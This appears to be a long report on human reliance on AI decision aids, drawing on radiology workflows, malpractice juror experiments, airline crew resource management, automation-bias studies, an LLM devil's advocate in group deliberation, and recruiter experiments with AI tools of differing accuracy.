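1. The radiologist searched the whole scan alone, first in coarse slices and then in fine ones. She followed each suspicious white spot through the neighbouring slices, because a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next and a nodule stops abruptly.
2. She clicked an icon, and the display jumped to the first spot the tool had circled.
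3. If she had not marked that spot herself, she zoomed in and scrolled back and forth through the tissue around it.
4. She changed the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density, and checked the patient's earlier scans to see whether it had grown.
5. She accepted or rejected the tool's finding, or combined it with her own, and completed her report.

One radiologist found that the tool had circled three spots he had not flagged. After investigating, he added two to his diagnosis and rejected the third. Another radiologist rejected two circled spots because they were bits of bone, which can look like nodules. The radiologists valued the tool enough that when its results failed to load one afternoon, one of them messaged and then phoned a technician, and set the case aside while she waited.

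Lebovitz and colleagues did not time the routine, but it clearly added time to each case. One radiologist said it was "worth the extra time in my mind". *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), an earlier paper on the same hospital, reports that a case could take anything from a few minutes to an hour. An extra minute would lengthen a three-minute case by a third but a 20-minute case by only a twentieth.

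### Why the other departments did not do this

Breast radiologists each evaluated more than 100 patients on a typical day, spending less than three minutes per patient on average. They glanced at the tool's marks and usually dismissed them because, after years of false alarms, they expected little from it. The hospital had a reason to buy such a tool even if its staff ignored it, because the US government has required insurers to pay for AI in breast screening since 2003.

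The breast tool also gave little help with the hardest part of the job, deciding whether an abnormality was malignant. Breast radiologists found it difficult to spot an abnormality too, but less so than to judge it, and a shape on the screen gave them no new evidence for that judgment. Chest radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule, perhaps one behind a rib. A circle showed them where to look, and they could then usually tell from the scan whether a nodule was there.

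Paediatric radiologists had very little to investigate when the tool disagreed with them. They worked from one X-ray and a textbook with a standard picture for each year of age, so they could only look at the same two pictures again. The tool also gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", which were too precise for them to check. Its developers could provide a map of which parts of the hand had influenced the estimate, but the hospital had not installed this feature.

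Lebovitz's earlier paper reports that paediatric radiologists altered the tool's estimate in more than 68% of cases. This figure can overstate their distrust, because some of the changes were as small as one month, and radiologists who reported whole years had to change "11 years 8 months" even if they broadly agreed with it. At least one colleague, though, had started to report ages in years and months herself.

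The earlier paper also describes the chest department less favorably, reporting that both chest and breast radiologists questioned themselves only briefly and rarely changed a diagnosis. The later paper draws on about twice as many cases and is probably more reliable, but the departments may have differed less than it suggests.

Neither paper shows who was right, because the researchers did not know which patients turned out to have cancer. The chest radiologists' routine may have increased their diagnostic accuracy, or only their confidence. If most of the breast tool's marks were false alarms, ignoring them may have been sensible given the three minutes available.

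### Why good predictions did not improve diagnoses

In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Five experienced chest specialists set the reference diagnoses. Each radiologist worked in four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI model's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The history included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, which the model was not given. The model gave only a probability for each disease.

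The model alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and the model's by about 18%, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their error, by 4%.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. The predictions helped when the model was confident that a disease was absent, and did harm when it gave a middling probability. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

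Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. Radiologists gave the model's predictions too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated the predictions as independent of that opinion, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. If the model's prediction were independent of the shadow, it would justify multiplying those odds by 4. But the prediction is largely based on the same shadow, so it justifies multiplying them by only 1.5.

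| How she combines the two | Odds of disease | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly, allowing for the overlap | 1.5 to 4 | 27% |
| As if the model's evidence were independent | 4 to 4 | 50% |
| As if independent, but at half weight (√4 = 2) | 2 to 4 | 33% |

The harm comes from counting the shadow twice. In the last row, this makes her move too far even though she has discounted the model. If discounting it were her only mistake, she would move in the right direction but stop short, and the prediction could not make her decisions worse.

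The chest radiologists' routine at the teaching hospital partly remedies this. When the tool circles a spot, a radiologist can zoom in to tell whether it has found something she missed or marked a shadow she has already considered. She can't do this when the tool gives only a probability, because it doesn't show her where to look.

The researchers offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, but it made no significant difference. In Holstein's model, people defer because checking takes effort. A reward can motivate them to check, but it can't help someone who is already trying hard and combining the evidence wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors.

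That conclusion may not apply to every tool. The model dates from 2019, and the participants had only a short introduction to it and no chance to learn from results over months of use. They also knew that nobody could sue them, because the patients were past cases.

### When radiologists stop disagreeing

Radiologists who use a tool for years may come to disagree with it less. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) tracked 389 radiologists across 117,063 scans as a US health system introduced a tool that detects blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. When the tool found no clot, they disagreed 2–3% of the time throughout.

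The researchers suggest that radiologists either learned which findings to trust or gradually developed automation bias. Pat
 death rates stayed roughly the same, which fits both explanations. Radiologists also varied widely around the average, with some rejecting half of the positive findings and others almost none.

The tool recorded how often each radiologist hovered over its alerts, a rough measure of attention. Those who hovered least and those who hovered most both agreed with 81% of its positive findings, compared with 91% for those in between. The researchers think those who hovered least bypassed the alerts, while those who hovered most examined them closely.

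Radiologists may also stop disagreeing with the tool because agreement feels safer. The study did not test this, but radiologists do think about lawsuits. Lebovitz describes one who had been sued over a scan he said he had read correctly. Afterwards, he put a carefully worded sentence in every report because "it makes me feel better", though he was not sure it would protect him.

### What jurors make of an ignored warning

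Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested whether an AI finding changes how people judge a radiologist's mistake. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, which appeared in the journal *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. These are the results for the brain bleed:

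| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also found no bleed | 50% |
| The AI also found no bleed, and jurors learned its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the bleed every time. The defence did almost 20 percentage points worse when an AI had found the bleed, but only about six points better when the AI had missed it too.

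The error rate in the third row was the false omission rate, the share of the AI's all-clears that are wrong. If jurors learn that this rate is low, they may infer that a bleed missed by both the AI and the radiologist was hard to see. A radiologist who has rejected a positive finding needs a different figure, the share of positive findings that are false alarms. If nine out of ten are false, dismissing one is routine. Bernstein thinks people often assume AI gets everything right, and that they are more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes errors.

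The jurors had a point, since a radiologist who receives a warning has more reason to look again than one who doesn't. But a court sees only the warning that turned out to be right, not the false alarms that the same radiologist correctly dismissed. Hindsight makes this worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that jurors find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing an abnormality that even a layperson can see once someone has pointed it out.

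McLaughlin and Spiess assumed that a mistake carries a larger penalty when a recommendation advised against it, and these verdicts are direct evidence of such a penalty. The managers in Kremer's study also penalised people for departing from AI advice, but a radiologist may face a jury trial as well as a smaller bonus.

### The price of a dismissed finding

A radiologist who accepts a false alarm orders another scan, mostly at the patient's and insurer's expense, but one who dismisses a real bleed may end up in court. Suppose she regards a missed bleed as 20 times as bad for her as an unnecessary scan. She will then dismiss a finding only if she thinks the chance of a bleed is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. If the AI's warning makes a miss a third worse for her, roughly in line with the verdicts, her threshold falls to about 3.6%.

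That is a small change, because she was already cautious. It would affect only patients whose risk she puts between 3.6% and 4.8%. But the penalty could be larger than the verdicts suggest if lawyers are also more likely to take a case when the file contains an ignored warning. A tool that flags many healthy people would also give her many more of these decisions. One breast radiologist told Lebovitz that if you followed up everything the tool marked, "your specificity would be down in the basement", meaning you would call back many healthy women. None of these studies measured whether fear of blame causes more false alarms in practice.

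Reading a scan twice seems to reduce the blame a radiologist faces. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up by Bernstein's team, presented the same brain bleed case to 282 participants. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% faulted a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. The 53% is close to the 56% who faulted a radiologist working without AI in the first experiment, although the two experiments had different participants.

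The chest department's routine might therefore protect radiologists as well as patients, if the hospital keeps a record of the second look. It would also take up some of the time AI is supposed to save. A hospital that praises its radiologists for speed would encourage them to read each image only once, which is the practice jurors punish most.

Mock jurors are an imperfect guide to real trials, where lawyers argue over the facts and expert witnesses explain them. The follow-up also can't show whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality too (AJMC, 2026). *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) points out that in some legal systems court-appointed experts, rather than juries, determine liability. An expert who knows how often these tools raise false alarms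 might give less weight to an ignored warning.

### More cancers without more false alarms

A Swedish breast screening trial called MASAI randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. False positives did not rise significantly, and the radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

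Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the specificity as 98.5% in both groups, so about 15 in every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm either way. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance.

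These radiologists did much better with AI than those in Agarwal's experiment, and the tool's accuracy is only one possible reason. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the Swedish system used the AI's risk score to send high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one, who could also see the AI's findings. The trial compared whole systems, so it can't show how much of the gain came from this sorting and how much from the way radiologists used the AI's advice.

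It also provides little evidence about the effect of American juries. Sweden compensates injured patients mainly through no-fault insurance, so a Swedish radiologist has less reason to accept a doubtful finding as protection against a lawsuit.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, handled disagreement differently. Radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus conference, even if the radiologists had seen nothing wrong. Nobody had to notice the disagreement or decide alone whether to dismiss the AI's finding. The hospital could use this approach elsewhere, though a conference takes several people's time and would be impractical for a tool that disagreed in most cases, as the older ones did.

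### What a better tool changes

As tools improve, radiologists who disagree with them will more often be wrong. Suppose a radiologist and a tool disagree in 100 cases, and exactly one of them is right each time. She can keep her own answer, accept the tool's, or investigate. Investigating leads her to the right answer in 90 cases.

| Cases in which the tool is right | Errors if she keeps her answer | Errors if she accepts the tool's | Errors if she investigates |
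|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| 95 | 95 | 5 | 10 |

Ignoring the weakest tool works fairly well, and investigating removes only ten more errors. This may have been the breast radiologists' situation. Investigating helps much more with the middling tool, because neither the radiologist nor the tool is reliable alone. With the best tool, investigating causes more errors than accepting its answer, because she rejects more right answers than wrong ones.

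However, the best tool's few errors may be easier to catch than the table assumes. In Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says that even an AI that is more reliable on average will make some mistakes that people would not. If four of the five remaining errors are obvious to a radiologist, one who overrides the tool only when it is plainly wrong would cut the errors from five to one. She would need to keep her own skill, which some endoscopists seem to have partly lost after working with AI.

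Better tools could also make it harder to defend a dismissed finding. A radiologist can now tell a jury that most of the tool's warnings are false. If only one in 20 were false, that argument would fail and the figure would count against her. To know which row of the table applies to it, a hospital would have to record each disagreement and later check it against biopsies and follow-up scans. It would have to start again whenever the supplier updated the tool.

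## Airline crews: how speaking up became routine, and whether it works against machine error

Airline pilots work in crews, unlike radiologists, who mostly decide alone whether to trust an AI finding. For more than 40 years, airlines have taught junior crew members to tell the captain when something looks wrong, through training called crew resource management (CRM). The law now requires CRM for pilots and cabin crew, and hospitals, armed forces and shipping companies have adopted it. It is an obvious model for an employer who wants staff to question AI, but it was designed for disagreements between people.

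### Two accidents and a workshop

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The KLM captain had started his take-off without clearance while the Pan Am plane was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other plane was clear. The captain said it was, and the engineer didn't press the point.

On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 with 189 people on board circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The other crew members mentioned the fuel but failed to make him see how little was left. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Investigators recommended teaching captains to involve their crews and everyone else in the cockpit to be more assertive.

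*Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026) traces the training to a workshop NASA held in 1979 in response to accidents like these. United launched the first course in 1981. According to Psych Safety's *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, it borrowed heavily from corporate management training, with psychological tests and games unrelated to flying, and pilots dismissed it as "charm school". Later courses dealt with the whole crew and with real flying problems, and by the mid-1990s airlines were building CRM into technical training.

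### What crews practise

Junior pilots learn to raise a concern in steps, each more forceful than the last. One widely taught version is called PACE, for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. On the Portland flight, it might have gone like this:

1. Probe: "How much fuel will we have when we land?"
2. Alert: "We only have about 15 minutes of fuel left."
3. Challenge: "If we keep circling, we'll run out before we reach the runway."
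4. Emergency: "Captain, you must turn towards the airport now."

The KLM engineer stopped after the first step. A pilot who has learned the steps knows what to say next if the captain brushes off a question. The captain has learned them too, so he is less likely to take a challenge as a personal attack.

Airlines also have rules that settle some disagreements in advance. At many airlines, if either pilot calls for a landing to be abandoned, the pilot flying must abandon it, and the two can discuss the decision once the plane has safely climbed away. Under another common rule, if the pilot flying fails to respond to two challenges, the other pilot takes control.

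Before a flight, a good captain asks the crew to speak up about anything he misses. This takes a few seconds and makes it expected that they will correct him. Crews also practise speaking up in a simulator. They fly a whole trip, deal with a fault the instructor has planned, and afterwards discuss who noticed what and who said so.

Pilots can also report their own mistakes. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential reports since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly. Airlines can then learn about errors that did not cause an accident. In *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues treat the training as one part of an organisation's strategy for managing error, alongside audits of how crews perform. An employer that copied only the classroom course would miss the reporting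 and the audits.

### Whether the training works

In *Team training in the skies* (2001), Salas, Burke and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management (CRM) training. Trainees generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour in the desired ways. But a 2006 update, *Does crew resource management training work?*, noted that the training's true impact had yet to be determined. Twenty years later, Pollitt and colleagues describe the evidence in similar terms. The two large reviews they cite could not establish whether the training makes organisations safer, and few recent studies have examined the question.

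Accidents are so rare that any effect of CRM training on them would be hard to detect. Suppose an airline averages one serious accident every four years. If it introduces training that does nothing, it should expect five accidents in the next 20 years, but it has about a one in eight chance of having two or fewer. Even if the training halved the risk, the airline could not easily distinguish this from luck. Aircraft, warning systems and simulators also improved over the same decades, so the long fall in accident rates can't show how much CRM contributed.

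The quality of the training varies too. Pollitt and colleagues report complaints that some airlines have reduced it to a "checkbox" exercise, with recycled slides or e-learning that a pilot completes alone. They also cite research in which many first officers, the pilots who fly alongside captains, hesitated to speak up where the flight deck lacked psychological safety. They drew on their own experience as captains, trainers and researchers and chose the literature without a fixed search protocol, so their review is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

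Overall, the evidence suggests that practice can change how crews talk to each other. That is useful, but an employer shouldn't assume that the same course would reduce errors with AI.

### Pilots who believed a false fire warning

CRM courses have covered the management of automation since the early 1990s, and experiments from that decade show why. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew simulated trips with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While preparing the pilots, the experimenters reminded them that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire besides the automated warning message. A false fire warning message then appeared during the flight. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine, yet they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

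These pilots knew the right rule and did not apply it. A lecture that taught them the rule again would probably have achieved little.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights where the automation sometimes missed a problem or gave a false instruction. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" supporting signs that had never appeared. This is a problem for any employer who asks staff to justify accepting an AI recommendation. A caseworker, for example, might sincerely describe evidence that she expected to see but didn't.

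### Why a second person did not help

A colleague might catch a machine's error that one person misses. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, on the simulated flying task described at the start of this report. The automated aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions, and the students again knew that their other instruments were always right. In each pair, the "pilot" steered and pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch the instruments while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

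On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same conclusion in the later journal version.

This is much worse than two people watching independently should do. If each misses 31% of the events (1.85 out of 6), both should miss only about 10% (0.31 × 0.31), or 0.6 out of 6. The co-pilots' sums explain some of the shortfall. Skitka also discusses social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. In her earlier experiment, students seemed to do this even when their only partner was a machine. The more they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility, the more events they missed (a correlation of 0.44) and the more wrong instructions they followed (0.66).

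She also varied the training, and half the students saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction. The prompt made no difference. The training did:

| What the students learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| People over-rely on such aids, how this causes errors, and that they must check | 2.59 |

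Only the third version made a statistically reliable difference, and students given it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. None of the versions reduced the number of events students missed. Naming the problem is easy and seems to help people question an instruction, but it doesn't help them notice an event the machine didn't flag.

The pairs were students who had no CRM training and had never worked together, so the experiment does not show that trained crews are equally poor at catching errors. In a parallel NASA study, professional pilots in two-person crews made the same kinds of error, but the study had no solo pilots for comparison.

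The results suggest that speaking up can help only when someone has noticed that something is wrong. The KLM engineer had noticed a possible danger and needed the confidence to insist, a problem that graded challenges solve. They don't help a student who hasn't noticed that a gauge is in the red, because that student first needs a reason to look at it.

Airlines partly address this problem by giving the two pilots different jobs. For example, one reads out a checklist item, and the other looks at the instrument and replies. An office could do something similar by having one person read the case without the AI's recommendation and another read the recommendation. They would then have two opinions to compare, like the chest radiologists who examined a scan before opening the tool's results. This would take two people's time, so it makes sense only for important cases or a random sample.

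### Making people answer for their accuracy

People might check more carefully if they had to account for their decisions to someone. In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues told some pilots they would be accountable, and it made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more. If so, requiring careless pilots to sign a form would not make them more careful.

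The same research group had more success with students, who made fewer errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Professional pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so another reminder in a simulator may add little, while students taking part for course credit have much more room to improve.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a smaller test in which 52 undergraduates identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance. Because the sample was so small, the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

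People also have a reason to check a forecast when they are accountable for accuracy, provided their employer can measure it. naviHealth's coordinators were instead accountable for matching the forecast.

Who they answer to may matter just as much. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla point out in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability can worsen decisions when people try to anticipate what a third party wants. A loan officer who must explain her overrides to the manager who bought the system may reasonably guess that he would prefer fewer of them. She would have less reason to guess this about an auditor who had no part in choosing the system.

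### Groups that follow AI more

Groups make many important decisions, and one might expect discussion to expose bad AI advice. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 people working alone with 233 people in 92 groups of up to three. Participants read profiles of real criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw the prediction of COMPAS, a risk tool that several US states have used. Groups discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed. Each correct answer earned 40 cents.

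Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Some groups used it as a tiebreaker when members disagreed, although nobody in the chatroom could ask it for its reasons. Groups were more confident than individuals when they correctly rejected the tool's advice, but they were no more accurate overall.

Following COMPAS more often made so little difference because it was right on only 56.7% of the cases in the pool. Suppose a group follows it 10 percentage points more often than an individual would, whether it is right or wrong. In 100 cases, the group gains 5.7 correct answers and loses 4.3, a net gain of 1.4. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, the group would gain nine and lose one. Greater deference therefore helps when a tool is accurate, except on the kinds of cases it handles badly.

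Groups whose members differed more in how they judged defendants followed COMPAS less, but they weren't more accurate. Choosing a diverse team may produce more disagreement with a tool's recommendations without making the team better at recognizing which ones are wrong.

The child protection experiment by Grimon and Mills gives a more hopeful view of groups. *Better Together?* suggests that deciding in teams may have helped staff benefit from a risk score, because groups can combine what their members know. However, the experiment couldn't compare teams with individuals directly. Discussion is also more useful when people have information that others in the group lack. The child protection staff had professional experience and detailed reports, whereas everyone in Chiang's chatrooms saw the same eight facts about a defendant.

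### An artificial devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against the group's preferred option to test it. When a person plays this role, colleagues find an objection less persuasive if they know the speaker doesn't believe it, and the speaker may worry about being disliked. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave the role to a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo.

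Groups again predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each member made a prediction alone, then saw a risk model's advice and discussed the case with the group, which decided by majority. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier offences out of the model's training data. The model was right 66% of the time overall but only 48% for those defendants.

The devil's advocate argued against either the risk model or the group's majority. It either asked questions at the start or took part in the whole discussion.

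| | Questions at the start only | Takes part throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Argues against the risk model | Slightly less underreliance, a borderline result | More appropriate reliance |
| Argues against the majority | No clear effect | No clear effect |

It makes sense for the advocate to challenge the risk model's advice rather than the majority, because opposing a majority that has already rejected the advice means defending the model. But the successful version helped mainly on ordinary cases, not on the defendants missing from the training data. GPT-3.5 could question the advice but had no information about that gap. A manager who knew about it could have told the groups directly which defendants to be careful about.

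People in the condition that produced the best decisions rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, probably because arguing with a persistent critic made them less sure of themselves. An employer who judged the method by a satisfaction survey would therefore drop the most effective version.

Current models can argue much more persuasively than GPT-3.5. That could help, but a persuasive objection to good advice does harm. If an AI tool is right nine times in ten, an advocate that always opposes it will be wrong nine times in ten, and staff may learn to ignore the advocate, as the breast radiologists ignored their tool's false alarms. Using the advocate only when the tool is unsure or staff disagree would reduce this problem.

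More recent work studies people with little power in a group, which is close to CRM's original concern. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior participant said an AI devil's advocate made them feel less alone in dissenting: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another doubted that it was worth the mental effort if the group reached the same decision anyway. Both could be right, since support may matter even to a dissenter who loses, but only if the discussion sometimes changes the outcome.

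*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) uses a gentler version for groups choosing between job applicants. Its instructions tell the model to state which candidate the group currently favours, pick a rival and argue for that rival in at most 75 words. The model must not invent facts or judge which qualities matter most. These limits are sensible because they leave the group to decide what it values and keep the objection short enough to read.

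### Challenging a captain and challenging a tool

Pollitt and colleagues want future CRM courses to train crews to challenge and verify the output of AI systems. Shively, Lachter and colleagues at NASA had already proposed extending CRM to automation. The recommendation is reasonable, but its closest experimental support is Skitka's training about automation bias, which reduced one kind of error and left the other unchanged.

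When a first officer questions a captain about fuel, his answer may tell her something she didn't know, such as that he has already arranged to land in five minutes. A worker who doubts a risk score can't get an answer from it. A language model can reply, but it may just repeat the data that caused its error, which doesn't help the worker judge whether the data are right.

Junior pilots needed training to challenge the captain because he can be embarrassed. A tool can't be, but disagreeing with it is often no easier, because somebody chose it, argued that it was worth the cost and promised that it would save time. Rejecting its advice can look like criticism of that manager, who isn't in the room and may see only a monthly count of overrides. One Allegheny supervisor worried about being accused of not using the tool.

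First officers and caseworkers who use AI also differ in their authority. A first officer who spots a danger usually has to persuade the captain, while a caseworker often has the formal power to decide. She doesn't need four increasingly forceful ways of objecting to the AI, but she may need them with a supervisor who asks why she keeps overriding it. She also bears less of the risk than a pilot, who will be on the plane if it crashes, because the harm from a wrong benefit decision falls on the claimant.

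The parts of CRM most worth copying are therefore the ones that involve managers. The manager who bought the tool could begin a team meeting by saying where it has been wrong lately and asking for more examples, which would serve the same purpose for staff as a captain's briefing does for a crew. Staff could also practise on old cases where the AI is known to have failed, and discuss what should have made them suspicious.

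Staff would also need somewhere safe to report a fault. Pilots in the United States send confidential reports to NASA, which does not employ or punish them. A hospital or public agency could send reports about an AI tool to a safety team outside the department that bought it. The hospital or agency could also tell the person who reported the fault what the team found, which Allegheny County often failed to do.

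## When the AI changes: recruiters, doctors and software engineers

People who work with an AI tool for months learn roughly where it fails. A new version can make that knowledge outdated, and a better tool may change how hard they look for mistakes. Over time, they may also lose some of their skill at finding those mistakes.

### Recruiters who took longer with a worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua uses a model similar to Holstein's, in which a worker can save effort by accepting the AI's answer, but he assumes that checking always gives the right answer. When the AI is better, the worker doubts its answers less and so checks less, and the errors she stops catching can outnumber those the AI stops making.

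Suppose she checks any case in which the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The old AI has a 5% chance of error in each of 50 easy cases and a 20% chance in each of 50 hard ones, so she checks the hard cases and lets through 2.5 errors on average. A new version has a 4% chance of error in the easy cases and 8% in the hard ones, so she stops checking and lets through six on average. The AI now makes about half as many errors, six instead of 12.5, but more than twice as many get past her. She also saves 50 checks, which could be worth it if the errors do little harm.

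To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelance platform. He paid them their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 CVs, for nearly 8,000 reviews in total, and decided which applicants to interview for a software job, judging only their mathematical ability. He had built the CVs from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew which decisions were right.

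Some recruiters worked without AI. The others had a tool that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85%, or one that displayed the correct answer. Dell'Acqua assigned the tools at random and told recruiters how accurate theirs was. Recruiters first practised on eight CVs, with feedback after each decision. The main results come from the last 32 CVs, which recruiters assessed without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

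| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per CV | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each CV than those with the 85% AI, a clear difference, but they did not open noticeably more sections of the CV. Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a weak tool makes people work harder than that a good one makes them lazy.

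The difference in accuracy is less certain. The one-point gap in right decisions could easily be chance. Dell'Acqua also combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, on a ten-point scale. On that measure, the group with the 75% AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

### Whether the recruiters were asleep

Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* brought the experiment to a wide audience. Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI became lazy and careless, and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". The second comparison is wrong, because recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those without AI.

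Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Mollick's account and makes a more basic objection. If the recruiters had accepted every recommendation from the 85% accurate AI, they would have been right 85% of the time, but they overrode some and were right only 74% of the time. On this view, they relied on the AI too little, and an employer should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

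The other figures support him. Recruiters with the 85% AI departed from its advice on about 26 CVs in 100. They got 74 in 100 right, so they must have corrected about eight of the AI's errors and replaced about 18 of its right answers with wrong ones. They seem more like Daniel, the invented worker whose overrides were mostly wrong, than like someone who had stopped paying attention.

The figures for the 75% AI are harder to believe. If they are right, recruiters caught nearly 24 of the 25 errors it made in every 100 CVs, although recruiters without AI got more than a quarter of all CVs wrong. Someone who ignored the tool would have agreed with it about 61% of the time by chance, which is more than the reported 53%. Either the two groups of figures measure slightly different things or one of them contains a mistake, so the 53% may not reliably show how closely people followed the weaker tool.

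Collins also points out that the recruiters' instructions differed in more than the percentage. Recruiters were told that the better tool had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This difference in wording could have produced the effect. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more hopeful about the result for time and effort.

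Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may get the best combined performance from a lower-quality AI. His data give little support for buying one, because the 85%-accurate AI alone would have beaten every group except the one with the answers. But the recruiters had only a short CV to go on, and could not phone a former employer or meet the applicant. Attention from staff who have private information is more valuable, and an employer could direct it to the cases where they are likely to know something instead of making the tool worse.

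### When an update moves the mistakes

Dell'Acqua's recruiters each used one tool throughout, but an employer's tool may change while people are using it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and after a year she knows that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. Her decisions may get worse even though the new version is more accurate overall.

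The same thing can happen to someone who has learned to distrust a tool. Suppose Amira decides 100 benefit claims a week, 20 of them from self-employed people. Her AI gets all 20 of those wrong and the other 80 right. She has noticed this, so she works out the self-employed claims herself, always correctly, and accepts the AI's answers on the rest. Then an update cuts the AI's errors from 20 to 15. The last column of the table shows what she would earn under the payments in Bansal's experiment: 4 cents for accepting a right answer, a loss of 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and nothing for working out an answer herself.

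| | AI errors | Claims she works out herself | Errors that get through | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 20 | 20 self-employed | 0 | $3.20 |
| Errors still on self-employed claims | 15 | 20 self-employed | 0 | $3.20 |
| Errors now on people who have just moved house | 15 | 20 self-employed | 15 | $0.20 |
| The same, once she has noticed | 15 | 15 recent movers | 0 | $3.40 |

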